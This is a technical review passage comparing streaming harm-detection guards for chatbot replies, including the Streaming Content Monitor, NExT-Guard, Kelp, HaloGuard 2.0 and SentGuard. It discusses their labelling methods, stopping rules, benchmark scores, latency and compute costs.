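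Training such a guard seems to require a label for every token, which people can rarely supply at scale. *From Judgment to Interference* derives the token labels for its FineHarm dataset from sentence labels. A language model first splits each response into sentences and labels them harmful or harmless. The researchers keep only responses whose sentence labels agree with the label of the whole response. A program then marks the nouns, verbs and adjectives in harmful sentences as harmful, and all other words as harmless. This method labels 46% of the sentences and 33% of the words in a typical group of harmful responses as harmful.

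These labels are noisy. In "Anyone who plants tulips is an idiot and should stay at home", the method would mark "plants" and "tulips" as harmful along with "idiot". A guard trained on many such sentences could learn to treat "tulips" as a sign of harm. The researchers acknowledge that parts of speech miss much of what makes a text harmful. They chose the method because a guard trained on its labels classified whole responses better (macro-F1 of 0.98) than guards trained on two other kinds of word label (0.93 and 0.90). That comparison does not measure whether the method labels the right words.

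Their guard, the Streaming Content Monitor, learns to score single tokens and whole responses together. An extra term in the training links the two. If r is the predicted probability that the response is harmful and t is the highest score of any token, training rewards a high value of

1 − r + r × t.

When the guard rates a response as harmful (r = 0.9) but finds no harmful token in it (t = 0.2), the consistency score is only 0.28. Raising t to 0.95 lifts the score to 0.96. In use, the monitor stops the response once k tokens have scored above a threshold, and k = 4 worked best.

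The researchers compared it with ordinary classifiers built on the same language models and trained on complete responses. The table gives macro-F1.

| Parameters | Ordinary classifier, whole response | Ordinary classifier, after every token | Streaming Content Monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 0.957 | 0.888 | 0.956 |
| 1.5 billion | 0.982 | 0.878 | 0.979 |
| 7 billion | 0.928 | 0.786 | 0.975 |

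The middle column shows how performance drops when a classifier checks a response repeatedly. When the largest ordinary classifier checked the response after every token, its false alarm rate rose from 7% to 37%, even though a stop required about ten suspicious tokens. The monitor avoided most of this drop and processed an average of only 18% of a response before its verdict. Raising k from 1 to 10 increased precision from about 0.84 to 0.98 and lowered recall from about 0.99 to 0.91. A high k also prevents the monitor from detecting a single harmful word, since one word rarely contains more than a few tokens.

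### Stopping before the harm begins

A guard that stops a harmful reply very early may have recognised the harm quickly or reacted to something else. *NExT-Guard* (Fang, Chen et al., 2026) tested this on 300 responses in which people had marked the harmful tokens, comparing the position of the first marked token with the point at which each guard intervened. The Streaming Content Monitor and Qwen3Guard-Stream, both trained on token labels, tended to intervene before any harmful content had appeared, which the researchers attribute to overreaction to isolated keywords.

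Their own method, NExT-Guard, needs no token labels. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a language model's activations into many separate features, only a few of which are active at once. For each feature j, the researchers take its highest activation in each of a set of safe and unsafe texts, and compute

s_j = (unsafe mean − safe mean) / (unsafe standard deviation + safe standard deviation).

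NExT-Guard keeps the roughly 32 features with the highest weights s_j. It computes a token's risk score by multiplying the token's activation on each of these features by s_j and adding the results, and it stops the reply when the score passes a threshold. Overall, its stopping points were close to the points that humans marked.

This comparison has limits. It covers only the distribution of stopping points, which could match the human marks even if many individual stops came too early or too late. The researchers also chose responses in which the harmful part was easy to locate. Every response contained harm, so an early stop still produced the right verdict, but it could produce a wrong one on harmless replies that begin the same way.

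The Streaming Content Monitor did much worse on outside tests than on FineHarm. Fang and colleagues report that it averaged an F1 of 0.745 on three sets of responses, compared with 0.770 for the best version of Qwen3Guard-Stream and 0.843 for NExT-Guard. NExT-Guard's lead over Qwen3Guard-Stream comes entirely from one of the three sets. On the other two, NExT-Guard averaged 0.82 and Qwen3Guard-Stream 0.84. The result is therefore better evidence that a guard can work without token labels than that it works better without them.

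*Kelp* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) also avoids token labels. Its small network takes the chatbot's activations as input and keeps a running memory of risk, so that weak signs can add up over several tokens. Training pushes the predictions for the first ten tokens of every response towards "harmless" and those for the last ten towards the response's true label, and penalises any fall in predicted risk. The steady rise matters because a single false trigger would halt the whole reply. But the method assumes that harmful replies start harmlessly, which is often untrue.

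### Training from the point where harm starts

*HaloGuard 2.0* offers a more direct explanation for early stops. Its training labels mark tokens as safe before the onset, the first character of the part that makes a response harmful, and mark all later tokens as unsafe. Training gives extra weight to the 16 tokens on either side of the onset because the guard learns from them when to intervene.

In the first training set, 98% of the harmful responses were harmful from the first token, so a guard could do well by looking at the prompt and ignoring the response. The developers tested for this shortcut with 332 pairs of responses. Each pair answered the same prompt, but one response turned harmful partway through and the other stayed safe. The guard flagged only the harmful response in 13.9% of pairs, both responses in 45.8%, and neither in 40.4%. It never flagged only the safe one. Its first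 flag on the harmful responses typically came 40 tokens before the harmful text began.

The developers then wrote about 106,000 corrective responses. Each safe response was paired with a harmful one, and about half of the harmful responses began with safe text. The developers trained a copy of the guard on these responses and averaged the copy's weights with the original's. On six English test sets, macro-F1 rose from 0.728 to 0.836, the overall false alarm rate fell from 23.0% to 14.3%, and the miss rate fell from 30.2% to 19.5%.

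Averaging the two models lost some of the improvement in timing. In an earlier round, the corrected model alone recognised the onset in 72.6% of cases and had a macro-F1 of 0.763, while the average of the two models recognised it in 47.6% and had a macro-F1 of 0.810. A guard that is better at judging whole responses can therefore be worse at finding where the harm is.

The final scores are probably somewhat optimistic because the developers based the corrective responses partly on the guard's mistakes on the same six test sets. They removed near-copies of the test items and found that choosing thresholds on half of each set lowered the scores by only 0.3 points, but training aimed at those particular weaknesses could still have raised the scores.

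The released guard stops a reply if one token reaches a probability of 0.975 or two in a row reach 0.70. The first condition lets it catch a one-word reply. Rules that require long runs of suspicious tokens cannot catch replies that short, but this weakness rarely shows up in test sets because they contain few very short harmful responses.

The guard was trained on texts of at most 2,048 tokens. For longer responses, it scores one window at the beginning and one at the end, which together cover about 4,000 tokens. This prevents a writer from hiding harmful text behind a moderately long harmless opening, but the guard would still not check the middle of a much longer response.

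### Judging a reply sentence by sentence

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SentGuard*, argue for inspecting text in units between the token and the whole response. They consider a token too small to carry much meaning, and checking only the complete response too late. Their guard gives a verdict at each punctuation mark, including commas, so its "sentences" average only about 10 tokens. Each verdict covers the whole reply so far, as with the token-level guards. The chatbot's newest words stay in a buffer, hidden from the user, until the guard passes them.

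The table gives averages over five test sets, calculated from the published results. A harmless response counts as a false alarm if the guard flags it at any point.

| Guard | Unit in training | Harmful responses flagged within two sentences | False alarms | F1 on whole responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SentGuard | Sentences and whole responses | 91% | 7% | 0.89 |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream | Tokens | 70% | 9% | – |
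| Qwen3Guard-Gen | Whole responses | 78% | 19% | 0.89 |
| WildGuard | Whole responses | 80% | 22% | 0.88 |
| GPT-5.5 | General model | 66% | 18% | 0.86 |

SentGuard flagged more harmful responses early and raised the fewest false alarms of the five. One of the test sets is the researchers' own and resembles SentGuard's training data. On the other four test sets, SentGuard and Qwen3Guard-Stream had similar false alarm rates (8.1% and 8.5%), but SentGuard flagged 91% of harmful responses within two sentences, compared with 78% for Qwen3Guard-Stream.

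Three of the guards are almost equally accurate when they see the whole response (last column), but their false alarm rates differ greatly when they judge it piece by piece. This suggests that training matters more than general ability. A comparison by Yu and colleagues supports this. On one test set, a version of SentGuard trained only on whole responses flagged 61% of harmful responses within two sentences. Training on partial responses as well raised this to 89%.

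It is less clear that sentences are a better unit than tokens, because SentGuard and Qwen3Guard-Stream differ in their training data and base models as well as their units. The main measure also counts a flag as a success if it comes before any harmful text, such as at the second sentence of a reply that turns harmful in its fifth. Yu and colleagues trained SentGuard to label the harmless beginnings of harmful replies as safe, which should make such early flags less common, but they did not measure how often these flags occur.

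Scores from different studies of streaming guards are also not comparable. *NExT-Guard* reports an F1 of 0.63 for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard-Gen on a test set called SafeRLHF, while *HaloGuard 2.0* reports 0.71 and *SentGuard* reports 0.93 on test sets with the same name. The studies must have used different samples, labels or settings, and the gap between their scores for this one model is larger than most differences between guards.

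### Delay and computing cost

SentGuard takes 36 milliseconds to check each piece of text, and an average reply in the study has 160 tokens split into 16 pieces. If the chatbot paused for each check, the delay would total 576 milliseconds. With the buffer, the chatbot writes the next piece while SentGuard checks the previous one. At 160 tokens per second, a piece takes 62.5 milliseconds to write, so only the final check adds a delay. At 320 tokens per second, SentGuard falls slightly behind and adds about a tenth of a second. These figures come from a simulation, not a live service.

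The buffer hides the delay but does not reduce the computation. Unless the guard stores its earlier calculations, it reads 10 tokens for the first verdict, 20 for the second, and so on up to 160 for the last, for a total of 1,360. That is 8.5 times the length of the reply, not counting the prompt and instructions.

Stopping early saves the chatbot from generating between 64 and 451 tokens per harmful reply, depending on the test set. If one reply in 1,000 is harmful, even the larger figure averages less than half a token per reply, so the savings would not offset the compute used to run the guard.

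When HaloGuard 2.0 monitors 64 replies at once on one H100 processor, each step takes 23.7 milliseconds and advances every reply by one token. This averages 0.37 milliseconds per token across all the replies, but the guard can only keep up with a chatbot that writes each reply at up to about 42 tokens per second. With a faster chatbot, it would have to process several tokens per step or fall behind. Any harmful words written before the guard flags a reply will also have reached the user, unless the service holds back a short buffer, as SentGuard does.

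### Matching the unit to the insertion

None of these studies reports results by both insertion size and inspection unit, so the following matches are inferences.

| Insertion | Suitable inspection unit | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Openly harmful word | Token, scored with its context | One word is under 2% of even a 64-word chunk |
| Coded or ironic word | Paragraph or more | The word looks harmless alone |
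| Phrase or sentence | Sentence, with the text before it | The unit contains the complete statement |
| Passage | Overlapping chunks of 256 to 512 words | The passage fills much of a chunk and stays whole |
| Harm spread through a document | Whole document | No smaller unit contains the evidence |

A system that must handle all of these needs more than one unit. For a 32,768-word document, or about 43,000 tokens, it could judge the whole text once and then each of the 185 overlapping chunks. Together, the chunks contain 1.45 times as many words as the document. If each chunk also needs 200 tokens of instructions, that adds 37,000 tokens, or 0.86 of a document. In total, the system would process about 3.3 times as many tokens as in a single reading.

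Flagging the document whenever one chunk looked harmful would still cause far too many false alarms. The system could instead send each suspicious chunk, with about 1,000 words of surrounding text, to a stronger judge. At a false alarm rate of 1% per chunk, a harmless document would produce an average of 1.85 suspicious chunks, so the judge would read about 6% of the document's length. If the judge costs ten times as much per word, this brings the total to about 3.9 readings. If it wrongly confirms 2% of the false alarms, the chance that the chunks cause a harmless document to be flagged falls from 84% to

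1 − (1 − 0.01 × 0.02)¹⁸⁵ = 3.6%.

The real rate would be higher, because wording that misleads a guard often misleads a stronger judge too. The second check also loses some true detections. If the guard catches 90% of harmful passages and the judge confirms 95% of those, recall is 85.5%. The single reading of the whole document is still the weakest part, because it has to find harmful text scattered through it under the conditions where guard models do worst.

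Chatbot replies can be checked with less computation if a small network screens them first and passes only some sentences to a guard like SentGuard. The network in *Kelp*, which has 20 million parameters, adds less than half a millisecond per token because it reuses the chatbot's own activations. That is at most 80 milliseconds for a 160-token reply. If a network like this passed on only 5% of the sentences, the average reply would need 0.8 guard verdicts instead of 16, and the guard's working time would fall from 576 milliseconds to about 29. The network's threshold would have to be low enough that sarcastic and coded sentences still reach the guard.
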